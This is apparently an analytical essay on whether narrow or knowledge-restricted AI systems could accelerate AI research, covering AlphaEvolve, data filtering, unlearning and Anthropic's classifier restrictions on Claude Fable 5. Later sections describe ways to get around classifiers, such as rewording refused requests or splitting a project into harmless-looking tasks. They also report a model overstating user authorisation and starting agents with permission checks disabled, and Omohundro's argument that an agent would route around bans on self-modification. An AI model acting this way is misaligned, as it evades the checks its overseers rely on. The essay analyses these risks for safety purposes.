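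People still do much of the work these searches depend on. The user typically supplies the scoring program, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid answers. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), people set the objective, built the tests and decided which results to accept. When progress stalled, they switched to another family of language models or had several agents debate the problem.

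Speeding up one kernel is also much easier than improving a whole training system. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which describes using AI to build such a system, points out that a kernel's speed and correctness can be measured in isolation. A training system is correct only if the entire training run goes as it should, so a test of one part can miss an error.

This kind of search is also more useful for AI than for materials because it needs an automatic score. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need manual experiments, which rules out making and testing a sample. A company that buys the tool to speed up its simulations of battery materials could use it unchanged to train a language model faster.

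### Chips and the materials in them

Narrow systems can also help AI developers by improving hardware. Google published AlphaChip in 2021, a system that learned by reinforcement learning to arrange the large blocks of a chip so that the wires between them are short. Google has used it to design several generations of its TPU AI chips. A group at the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2023 that older methods often did as well or better. Google replied that the group had not first trained AlphaChip on earlier chips, as the method requires. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but even a system this narrow can be used to design AI hardware.

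AlphaEvolve's first contribution to a TPU was small. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that Google's existing design software found the same saving later in the process. Google DeepMind says that by 2026 engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve on the next generation of TPUs and had built one of its more surprising circuits into the silicon. The company hasn't said how much faster or more efficient the chips became. Outside Google, the semiconductor company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography (the process that prints circuits onto silicon) several times faster.

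A materials system can help improve computer hardware without any information about circuits. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) used MatterGen to generate crystals of hafnium, zirconium and oxygen. One form of this material is ferroelectric, meaning that it keeps an electric polarisation when the power is off, so it is attractive for computer memory. That form is typically about 0.05 electronvolts per atom less stable than the ordinary one. The researchers therefore requested crystals about 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the most stable combination of the same elements, because a request for the most stable crystal could have missed the ferroelectric form. MatterGen had no information about what the crystals were for.

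A new chip material found by a narrow AI system for materials science helps AI progress only after engineers have learned to deposit it evenly and a factory has adopted it. Intel began selling processors with a hafnium-based insulator in 2007, after about a decade of research across the industry. This delay gives governments and companies time to respond. But once better chips are on sale, they help every AI developer who can buy them, including those who take fewer precautions than the developer of the materials system.

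### A small saving and a compounding loop

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so when it shortens Gemini's training, Gemini is literally helping to improve itself. The published figures are a 23 per cent speedup of one kernel and a 1 per cent saving in total training time. A 23 per cent speedup cuts the kernel's running time by about 19 per cent, so the kernel must have taken only about 5 per cent of training time to begin with. Making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that 5 per cent.

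If Google found 70 separate savings of 1 per cent elsewhere, each applying to the time that remained, training time would fall by about half. This would matter a great deal to AI progress, but it wouldn't be a compounding loop, in which each improvement makes the next one larger or quicker to find.

A 1 per cent saving shortens a 100-day training run by one day, or lets Google do about 1 per cent more training in the original time. On the generous assumption that 1 per cent more training makes the next Gemini 1 per cent better at finding savings, the next search saves 1.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The feedback therefore adds about a quarter of an hour to a saving of one day.

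More generally, let *g* be the first gain and *r* the extra gain that each unit of gain causes in the next round. The total from the first gain and its consequences is

*g* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *g* / (1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1

In the example, *r* is about 0.01, so an initial gain of 1 per cent grows to a total of only about 1.01 per cent. If *r* were 0.5, the total would be 2 per cent. The total has no limit only when *r* reaches 1, which would require feedback about a hundred times stronger than in the example.

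The example counts only computing time, so it probably understates the feedback. AlphaEvolve also saves engineers weeks or months they can spend on larger improvements. Novikov and colleagues found that the search works better with a stronger language model, so some feedback exists, but they didn't measure how much a faster training run improves the next search. A much larger *r* would be more likely if AI systems also chose what to improve and wrote the scoring programs, because people would no longer have to spend months defining the problem before each search.

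## Removing knowledge of AI research from a general model

With a narrow system, people or another AI must choose the questions and combine the answers. A developer who wants one system to do more of that work could build a general model that lacks only knowledge of AI research. Data filtering leaves chosen subjects out of the training data so that the model never learns them. Unlearning removes knowledge from a model that has already been trained. The most relevant experiments come from researchers who want to stop models from helping people make weapons, so they usually remove knowledge of biology or medicine.

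### Leaving a subject out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to build a model that knows ordinary biology but not the kind that could help someone make a biological weapon. They worked in four steps:

1. They had a language model read 24,453 documents on the hazardous subject and list the key terms.
2. A program searched all the training documents for these terms. It kept every document with fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent of the total.
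3. In the strict version, they discarded the rest. In a milder version, for the last part of training, a small classifier read the flagged documents and put back those it judged harmless.
4. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what was left. Each model saw 550 billion tokens, as many as an unfiltered model they trained for comparison.

The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

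O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the original questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of common sense or of knowledge of other subjects.

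The next test was whether more training would bring the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on text about the missing subject, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training could withstand. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues agree that this isn't much. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good text, since one public collection of documents and test questions on hazardous subjects cost over $200,000 to make. Good text for teaching a model AI research would be much easier to find, because researchers publish so many of their papers and so much of their code.

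Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when the prompt included the abstract. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. It stopped models from using the abstracts, but no longer worked once the models also had further training on the subject.

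A filter that judges whole documents can miss short passages on the unwanted subject in texts about something else, and a model can learn from those passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

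The largest of these models predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead of individual tokens, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering made them slightly worse at biology and had no noticeable effect on their knowledge of less related subjects. Filtering had more effect on larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if a very capable model can learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

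### Confining a subject to removable parts

A developer who filters data needs a separate training run for every combination of subjects. The developer can instead train the model on everything but confine one subject to a part of the model that they can delete.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed knowledge of biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, only the reserved weights could change. They switched those weights off for some of the other articles so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The resulting model did worse on biology than models trained on filtered data that were equally good at other subjects. The method made training about 5 or 6 per cent less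 efficient.

It also works well when some of the text is unlabelled. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. Training had apparently stored most of what the model learned from the unlabelled text in the reserved weights, though nobody had directed it there.

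Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their network has a core and a small extra module for each subject, and in each layer it calculates

output = core(*h*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*h*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*h*) + …

where *h* is the input to the layer and each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. They made modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 possible combinations.

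Roland and colleagues measure what a model has lost by calculating the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would be enough to predict text on the subject equally well. A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing. With labels on only half the training text, the average ratio for switched-off subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for data filtering. Their method did better than filtering, but a model with a ratio of 0.60 has still learned a good deal about the subject. With full labels, the method's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

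The developer of an AI for materials science could confine knowledge of AI research to a separate module and delete it before using the system. Keeping the module for trusted staff would be convenient, but the developer would still have a system that can do AI research and would have to control who can switch the module on. Roland and colleagues judged their models only by how well the models predicted text. None of these models could carry out a research project, so it remains unclear how much research ability a model that could do so would lose if its module were deleted.

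### Unlearning

Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch. Unlearning is cheaper, because it starts with a finished model. The developer collects a forget set of questions and answers that the model should lose and a retain set that it should keep. One common method then adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

average of log *p*(answer) over the forget set − λ × average of log *p*(answer) over the retain set

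Here *p*(answer) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded answer. Reducing the first average makes the answers to be forgotten less likely. The second term counters any loss of the retained answers, and λ sets its weight. Other methods push the model's internal activity towards random noise whenever the subject comes up.

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) list the tests for a model that has unlearned a subject. The model should fail questions on that subject however they are worded, do as well as before on everything else, and be hard to teach the subject again.

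Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, applied the first of these tests to 438 claims from papers in computer science and medicine and from papers that journals had retracted. They wrote two sets of differently worded questions about the same claims, used one set for unlearning and tested the model on both. If the model had really lost a claim, its score should have fallen on both sets. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers before and after unlearning:

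| Model and source of claims | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, computer science | 94 → 58 | 89 → 88 | 59 → 56 |
| Llama 3, medicine | 72 → 27 | 56 → 15 | 65 → 47 |
| Llama 3, retracted papers | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 65 → 51 |

Most results resembled the first row. The model gave fewer correct answers to the questions it had trained on, but could still answer other questions about the same claims, so Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly suppress particular wordings. The other two rows are exceptions, and come from a different method. It made the model worse at both sets of questions, but also lowered its general knowledge score by 14 points or more, which is too much for a system that has to do difficult science.

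Unlearned models also relearn quickly. Shilov and colleagues used a leading unlearning method to remove biology from a model, and it caught up with an ordinary model after 50 steps of further training, while their own model and a strictly filtered one each took 350. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing the same unlearning method took only about a thirteenth as much further training as undoing their best filter. A developer who can afford to train from scratch therefore has good reason to prefer filtering or removable modules.

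### The overlap with mathematics and programming

Rathi and Radford's result is encouraging for a minimal system, because filtering out medicine left most of the model's knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. Roland and colleagues' Lisp module is similar, since the other programming languages stayed in the core. But removing Lisp doesn't remove the ability to program, while a filter for AI research has to remove an ability that draws on calculus, linear algebra, statistics and Python, all of which a materials AI needs.

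A narrow filter would drop papers, textbooks and code about neural networks and leave the mathematics alone. The model would lack the names and details of current methods but keep most of the skills people use to develop them. A broad filter would also remove numerical optimisation and much of statistics, which would probably make the model worse at materials science. Even in an easier case, when Shilov and colleagues filtered only biology articles out of Wikipedia, the model also got slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with wanted ones, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

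Choosing the documents would also be harder. A list of key terms works fairly well for dangerous viruses because their names rarely appear elsewhere, but "gradient", "network", "training" and "loss" appear throughout science and engineering. Even for hazardous biology, Shilov and colleagues report that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was set to catch 98 per cent of the relevant documents, only 44 per cent of those it flagged were relevant.

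The developer also has to decide whether to filter out materials science papers on neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. The model can learn the basic method of AI research from these papers. If the developer removes them, the model can still run a finished force predictor but will struggle to build a new one.

Filters can also miss text that teaches a skill, because they select text by subject and that text may be about something else. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text related to medical knowledge, which isn't quite the same as the text that makes a model better at medicine. The difference is probably larger for AI research. A filter for machine learning would leave in papers on drug trials, from which a model could learn to design a fair comparison, and forum posts about weather simulations, from which it could learn to find a numerical error.

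O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that come from a small part of the training data. Some knowledge used in AI research fits that description, such as which settings keep a large training run stable. The judgement needed to choose a good experiment does not, and a materials AI needs that judgement for its own work.

### A short core that people can supply

The basic method of training a language model fits in a few hundred lines of code. In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published microgpt, which trains a tiny language model in about 200 lines of Python without external libraries. It is too slow for serious use. His older nanoGPT, which relies on PyTorch, can train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. It defines the network in about 300 lines and trains it in about 300 more, which is about a dozen printed pages in total.

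Anyone who can give the system documents could give it those pages. O'Brien and colleagues' test with abstracts suggests that filtering wouldn't stop a model from using them, but doesn't show how well the model would do, because the abstracts contained the answers to the test questions. To improve a training program, a model must work out why each part is there and what might be better, which a few hundred lines of code don't explain.

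The program also leaves out the practical know-how of AI companies. A filtered model, like any outsider, would have to rediscover it by experiment. For the largest models, those experiments would take a lot of computing power, which the developer controls.

The developer also controls what the system can read. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give a filtered model a database on a sensitive subject only when it works for trusted users. A materials AI could similarly have a library of chemistry and physics papers and no access to the web. But this restriction would do more than the filtering to keep AI research out, and it would have to hold for as long as the system was in use. It would also have to cover the system's other software, since a standard scientific Python installation may include a machine learning library and its documentation.

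### Rediscovery

The system might work out the missing knowledge for itself, even without outside information. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge across different fields. For example, a model might rebuild a way to break into computers from basic programming concepts, or find a dangerous chemical synthesis by combining harmless chemistry. They present this as an open problem and don't measure how often it happens.

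Neural networks look fairly easy to rediscover. A scientist who fits a curve to measurements chooses a formula with adjustable numbers and changes them to reduce the error. Training a network is the same procedure with a much more flexible formula and far more numbers. The main extra step is backpropagation, an efficient way of calculating how each number affects the error, which follows from the chain rule of basic calculus. Several researchers worked it out independently between the 1960s and the 1980s.

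Modern methods took longer to develop. The transformer dates only from 2017, and thousands of people had worked on neural networks by then. Slow computers and small datasets caused part of the delay, so we can't use it to estimate how long an AI with modern hardware would need to develop them. A system that knew only about curve fitting would still be a long way from improving the best current models.

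A pivotal task may require the system to discover things about materials that no human team could. Such a system could probably also rediscover an AI method that several people found decades ago. Removing the knowledge is therefore most likely to last in a system that isn't very good at making discoveries. But to rediscover the method, the system would need some reason to look for it, such as a materials problem that calls for a better way to fit data, and computing time to test its ideas.

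*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a test for rediscovery, though its purpose is to learn whether language models can produce new scientific knowledge or only recombine what they have read. The experimenter picks a known result and removes it from a model, along with every rewording of it and every intermediate result that leads to it. After checking that none of this remains, the experimenter gives the model basic principles and tools and asks it to find the result again. One of Yang's examples is a fast method of searching for a word in a text, which suits the test because a computer can check whether the model's new program works.

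Yang hasn't run the test. If the model succeeded, that would be bad for a minimal system, since it would mean that removing the knowledge hadn't removed the ability. Deciding how much to remove would also be hard. For example, leaving in the chain rule gives the model much of what it needs for backpropagation, but removing it would make the model of little use in physics.

### The missing experiment

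None of the experiments above removed machine learning from a model and then measured both its scientific ability and its AI research ability. An experiment that did so could begin with four models of the same size, each trained on the same number of tokens:

- one trained on unfiltered text
- one trained without text on machine learning
- one trained without text on machine learning or the neighbouring parts of statistics, optimisation and materials science
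- one trained without a random selection of documents, equal in amount to those removed for the third model

The fourth model would show how much of any decline came simply from having less varied text.

Each model would then attempt two kinds of project. In materials science, it might find a stable compound by simulation and plan how to make it, with a finished force predictor available as a tool. In AI research, it might try to shorten the training time of a small language model, as agents have already done with nanoGPT. A filtered model might do badly only because it lacks some basic information, so the experimenters would run the AI projects with no help, with a short training program and a textbook, and after measured amounts of further training on the subject. To test whether the model could rediscover the missing knowledge, they would give it plenty of time and computing power but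 no information about neural networks.

The best result for a minimal system would be a filtered model that does about as well as the fourth model in materials science but fails at AI research even when given the program and the textbook. If it fails only without help, filtering has some value, but the developer must also control everything the system reads. If it succeeds without help, filtering has achieved very little.

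The amount of computation needed is probably the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues' models were far too weak to carry out research projects. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take roughly 280 times as much computation as training one of theirs, and the result would still be weak by current standards. Removable modules could reduce the computation needed. If the method works at that scale, one training run with separate modules for machine learning, statistics and neural networks in chemistry would produce models with any combination of these subjects.

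Using unlearning to remove knowledge of machine learning from an existing open model would be much cheaper, but if the model then trained a neural network, it would be hard to tell whether it had rediscovered the method or remembered it. Paul and colleagues found that models often keep claims they seem to have lost. Small models trained on filtered data avoid this problem, but they are too weak for a fair test of rediscovery. Even if a small model fails to reinvent backpropagation, a system strong enough to design materials that no human team could design might still succeed.

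## Blocking requests for AI research in a model that can do it

A developer who can't remove knowledge of AI research, or doesn't want to, can leave it in the model and block the requests that would use it. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which at the time only vetted partners could use. The two therefore have the same underlying ability to do AI research and differ only in the safeguards around them.

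Most of these safeguards are classifiers, separate models that read requests or answers and flag those on a restricted subject. When one flags a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic at first treated requests about building frontier AI (the most capable models) differently, but changed this within two days after an outcry from researchers.

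### Weaker answers without notice

The software developer Simon Willison quoted the original rule in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Fable 5 would answer requests aimed at frontier AI development less well than it could, and Anthropic wouldn't tell the user. Anthropic estimated that the rule would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

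Anthropic named three ways to weaken an answer. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, which a developer can switch on for some requests and leave off for others. A steering vector changes the model's internal activity while it works. If *h* is the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces, the developer replaces it with

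*h* + *c* × *v*

where *v* is a direction that corresponds to some behaviour, and *c* sets how strongly to push the model towards that behaviour or away from it.

These methods can do more damage than the developer intends. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase apparent distress, but Anthropic gave no figure for how much it worsened the model's answers.

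### Where Anthropic drew the line

Anthropic gave three examples of restricted work: building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure for training one model across many chips, and designing chips for machine learning. It said the restriction "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research".

The block was meant to allow tasks that AI research shares with materials science, so a chemist who trains an interatomic potential on one chip should have no trouble. The largest potentials are a harder case. The code that spreads a network across many chips is much the same whether the network predicts forces or words, so a classifier given only the code might not be able to distinguish these potentials from language models.

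The safeguards probably didn't block a good deal of AI research. With them on, Fable 5 came first on FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long engineering problems. Some are in machine learning research, such as designing a new rule for updating a network's weights during training. But Anthropic gives only an overall ranking, so we can't tell how Fable 5 did on the machine learning problems.

### Anthropic's reasons

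Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up AI development as a whole, although it was uncertain how severe that risk is. In particular, it didn't want to help other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that a technical barrier would keep it from helping the developers most willing to break that rule.

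The original passage also mentioned that recent models can accelerate their own development. According to it-daily's *AI safety controls become transparent*, Anthropic added national security as a reason after the change, and a spokesperson referred to the lead the United States and its allies have in advanced chips and software.

These reasons mostly concern what other people might build with Fable 5, and they fit a commercial motive as well as a safety one. A review of the release on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, says that Anthropic may have had both motives and that the restriction is legitimate either way. The restriction does not slow Anthropic's own research. To do that, the company would need a separate limit on its own use of the model.

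### The objections

Many critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Anthropic had disclosed the restriction on page 13 of the 319-page system card, though Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that the documentation didn't disclose it. But users couldn't find out whether the restriction had affected a particular answer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the practice "shockingly hostile".

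Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model is itself misaligned if it becomes less intelligent without telling its user. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, and asked why it hadn't used a classifier for AI research too. The different treatment made him suspect that Anthropic wanted to protect its market position.

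Secrecy also makes the model harder to measure. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a worry that academic researchers would no longer be able to benchmark the model. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on building a pretraining pipeline could have taken a low score to mean that the model lacked the ability, when a safeguard was holding it back.

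*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several other objections that apply even if the restriction is visible. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He expected the frontier to keep advancing and the imbalance of power to grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the restrictions would hurt people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. He thought concentrating such abilities in a few companies slows science and is bad for humanity overall. Ball said the policy had strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI risks to justify a monopoly.

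Howard's objection and Anthropic's main reason can both be right. If other developers are less careful than Anthropic, slowing them down reduces one danger but also gives Anthropic a larger lead. Which effect matters more depends on how much more careful Anthropic is and what it does with the lead. Lambert would probably dispute that slowing others down reduces danger, because he thinks researchers outside the largest companies make AI safer by understanding it and spreading that understanding.

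### The visible version

Anthropic announced the change late on 10 June, US time, and revised the system card the next day. In its apps, a request that the classifier flags now goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set another model to answer automatically. *Refusals and fallback*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists a refusal category for requests that could help build competing AI models and warns that harmless machine learning work can also trigger it.

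Lambert said the change dealt with one of his main concerns but did not fully restore his trust. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to stop refusing such requests altogether.

A blocked user gets Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Fable 5 is considerably better, scoring 80 per cent on SWE-bench Pro compared with 69.2 per cent for Opus 4.8, but agents running on Opus 4.8 can already handle much of the engineering in an AI research project. The restriction therefore reduces how much Anthropic's models speed up frontier AI development, but doesn't stop them from helping with it.

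### Why a visible safeguard raises more false alarms

Anthropic said in its announcement that it had kept the safeguard secret in order to release the model quickly. When users can see a safeguard working, they can reword a request until it gets through. To catch the reworded versions, the classifier has to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Users who can't tell when a safeguard is active learn less from each attempt, so the developer can target the safeguard more narrowly. Anthropic therefore warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false alarms while it improved the classifiers.

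False alarms are hard to avoid when few requests concern frontier AI development. Suppose that 300 of 1,000,000 requests do, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 285 requests correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so about 22 per cent of its flags would be right.

In general, the share of flags that are right is

(*p* × *c*) / (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

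where *p* is the share of requests that are on the restricted subject, *c* is the fraction of these that the classifier catches, and *f* is the fraction of other requests that it wrongly flags. Because *p* is so small here, even a tiny *f* produces more wrong flags than right ones. The table compares that classifier with a narrower one and a broader one, again with assumed rates:

| Classifier | Share caught | Share of other requests wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
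|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 80% | 0.01% | 240 | 100 | 71% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 285 | 1,000 | 22% |
| Broad | 99% | 1% | 297 | 9,997 | 3% |

Moving from the middle classifier to the broad one catches 12 more requests and adds about 9,000 false alarms.

Anthropic's estimate that the secret version affected 0.03 per cent of all traffic, or about 300 requests in a million, is consistent with its account of narrow targeting. Even if all of those requests were flagged wrongly, the rate of false alarms would have been about 0.03 per cent, less than a third of the rate assumed for the middle classifier. Anthropic hasn't published the corresponding figure for the visible version.

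Rewording refused requests is a serious problem even for an accurate classifier. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a user may learn from each refusal how to word the next request. But a series of refusals from one account may also alert the developer.

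Anthropic has since made probing more expensive. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that, at launch, Anthropic charged nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. In later documentation, Anthropic says it charges for such refusals when they concern AI development, biology or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Users whose harmless requests are blocked by mistake presumably pay as well.

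The other classifiers suggest how many harmless requests a cautious developer may block. The day after the release, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker model. According to Anthropic's launch post, which Lambert quotes, more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming test, safety refusals moved 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts to Opus 4.8. The AI development safeguard probably didn't cause those switches, since at launch it weakened answers instead of changing the model. Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent on the test, against 88 for Mythos 5 and 82.7 for Opus 4.8.

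### Science and AI research behind separate barriers

The same release restricted frontier biology for a different reason. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons, so it gave Fable 5 classifiers that block advanced biology research. It planned to give vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. Anthropic's later post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 still hands over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

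This is a useful precedent for a developer of a materials AI. The model uses the same weights for biology and AI research, but Anthropic could set different rules for each and plan to open one to selected users. A materials company could likewise let its staff use a model for chemistry and block AI research, without having to separate the two abilities inside the model. Projects that belong to both fields are harder to handle. Someone training a very large network on protein data could trigger both barriers, as Neyshabur's complaint suggests.

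### Later models and other developers

Fable 5's visible restriction was in use only briefly at first. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that accompanies an archived copy of the system card, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US government export-control directive. When Anthropic brought the models back, it added a cybersecurity classifier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* quotes the company acknowledging that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. AI researchers do a lot of both, so they could meet more refusals even when their work is unrelated to frontier models.

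It is unclear whether Anthropic kept the restriction on AI development in the next model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, again describes one set of weights in two versions. Its summary and introduction mention safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but not for AI development. The omission is only weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the restriction, because a summary may leave out a safeguard that affects few users.

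It is also unclear whether any other developer blocks such requests. Understanding AI wrote in June that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, but it was assessing the filters as a whole. OpenAI's terms have long forbidden customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. These terms can deter companies that fear a lawsuit, but unlike a classifier, they don't block requests.

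### Outside users and a system acting on its own

Anthropic's experience shows that a developer can quickly restrict outside users from one use of a general model, but it provides much less evidence about how well the restriction holds. The system card reports extensive attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards and concludes that breaking them is extremely difficult, though not impossible. Those tests don't measure how often a determined AI developer could get past the classifier for AI research.

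A user might avoid triggering the classifier by asking for help with one small task at a time. Building a training system involves many ordinary jobs, such as loading files faster, fixing a fault in how two machines communicate, or finding out why a program runs out of memory, and each request could look harmless on its own. To notice the larger project, the developer would have to connect requests made over weeks, perhaps from several accounts, and would then probably mistakenly flag more companies doing normal software work.

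The block also stops working if someone steals the weights. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state attacker who made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. A thief who had the weights would also have the model's AI research ability. Filtering the training data would give some protection, because the thief would still have to teach the model the missing subject.

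None of this tests a system that starts AI research on its own. The classifier is meant to stop outside customers who ask for help with frontier AI. But an AI working on materials science might decide to train a better network halfway through a project that nobody would think to block. A developer could run a classifier on each of the system's own steps, though that classifier would have to withstand the system itself, which may be better than most users at getting around it.

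Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1 provides a little evidence on this. The company's monitoring found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In some very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks switched off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs Anthropic monitored. Anthropic says the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal. A materials AI could have the same reason to get around a classifier that stopped it from training a network to speed up its simulations.

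## Designing a system that does not improve itself

A classifier that reads customers' requests won't stop an AI that takes up AI research during its own work. A non-self-improving system, which runs on algorithms its makers understand and doesn't extensively modify itself, would avoid that problem if someone could build one. According to Arbital, intending to build one isn't enough. The design may also need corrigibility, which means that the AI accepts its operators' corrections and doesn't look for ways around their limits.

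### Why a scientific goal could lead to self-improvement

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that goal-seeking AI systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk, he applies this argument even to a robot that only plays chess. A system that chooses actions by their effect on its goal will rate a change highly if it makes the system's algorithms more efficient or helps it learn faster in its field, because such a change improves everything the system does from then on.

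The argument needs a system that chooses actions in this way and can foresee the benefit of a change to itself. A program that predicts the forces between atoms does neither. An agent that runs a materials project for months may do both, and a longer project makes an improvement worth more. Suppose the project needs *T* hours of simulation, and the agent could spend *b* hours writing a new program that runs *s* times as fast. Writing it saves time if

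*b* + *T*/*s* < *T*

If the new program is twice as fast, it is worth up to 5 hours of work in a 10-hour project and up to 5,000 hours in a 10,000-hour one. A developer could weaken the incentive by giving the system only short jobs, each with its own goal, so that few improvements would save more time than they took to make. People or another AI would then have to plan the project as a whole.

A system that can't change its own code might still build tools to think with, like the people in Yudkowsky's calculator example. Arbital warns that this could happen if the way the AI thinks about a problem differs greatly from the way it would prefer to think about it. Constant supervision might catch most cases but could miss some.

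A developer could give a materials AI a fast simulator and well-tested force predictors at the start, so that it has less reason to build its own. This would work only for needs the developer could predict, and a project that requires new research will have some that the developer could not.

### What a ban on changing weights leaves open

Omohundro considered two ways to stop a system from changing itself. The developer could put barriers in the operating system between the AI and its code, or give the AI a goal that makes it averse to editing itself. He expected a powerful system to treat either as a problem to solve. It might build other agents to do the computations it can't do itself. It might also add an interpreted layer, a second program that runs on top of its original code, and change only that layer.

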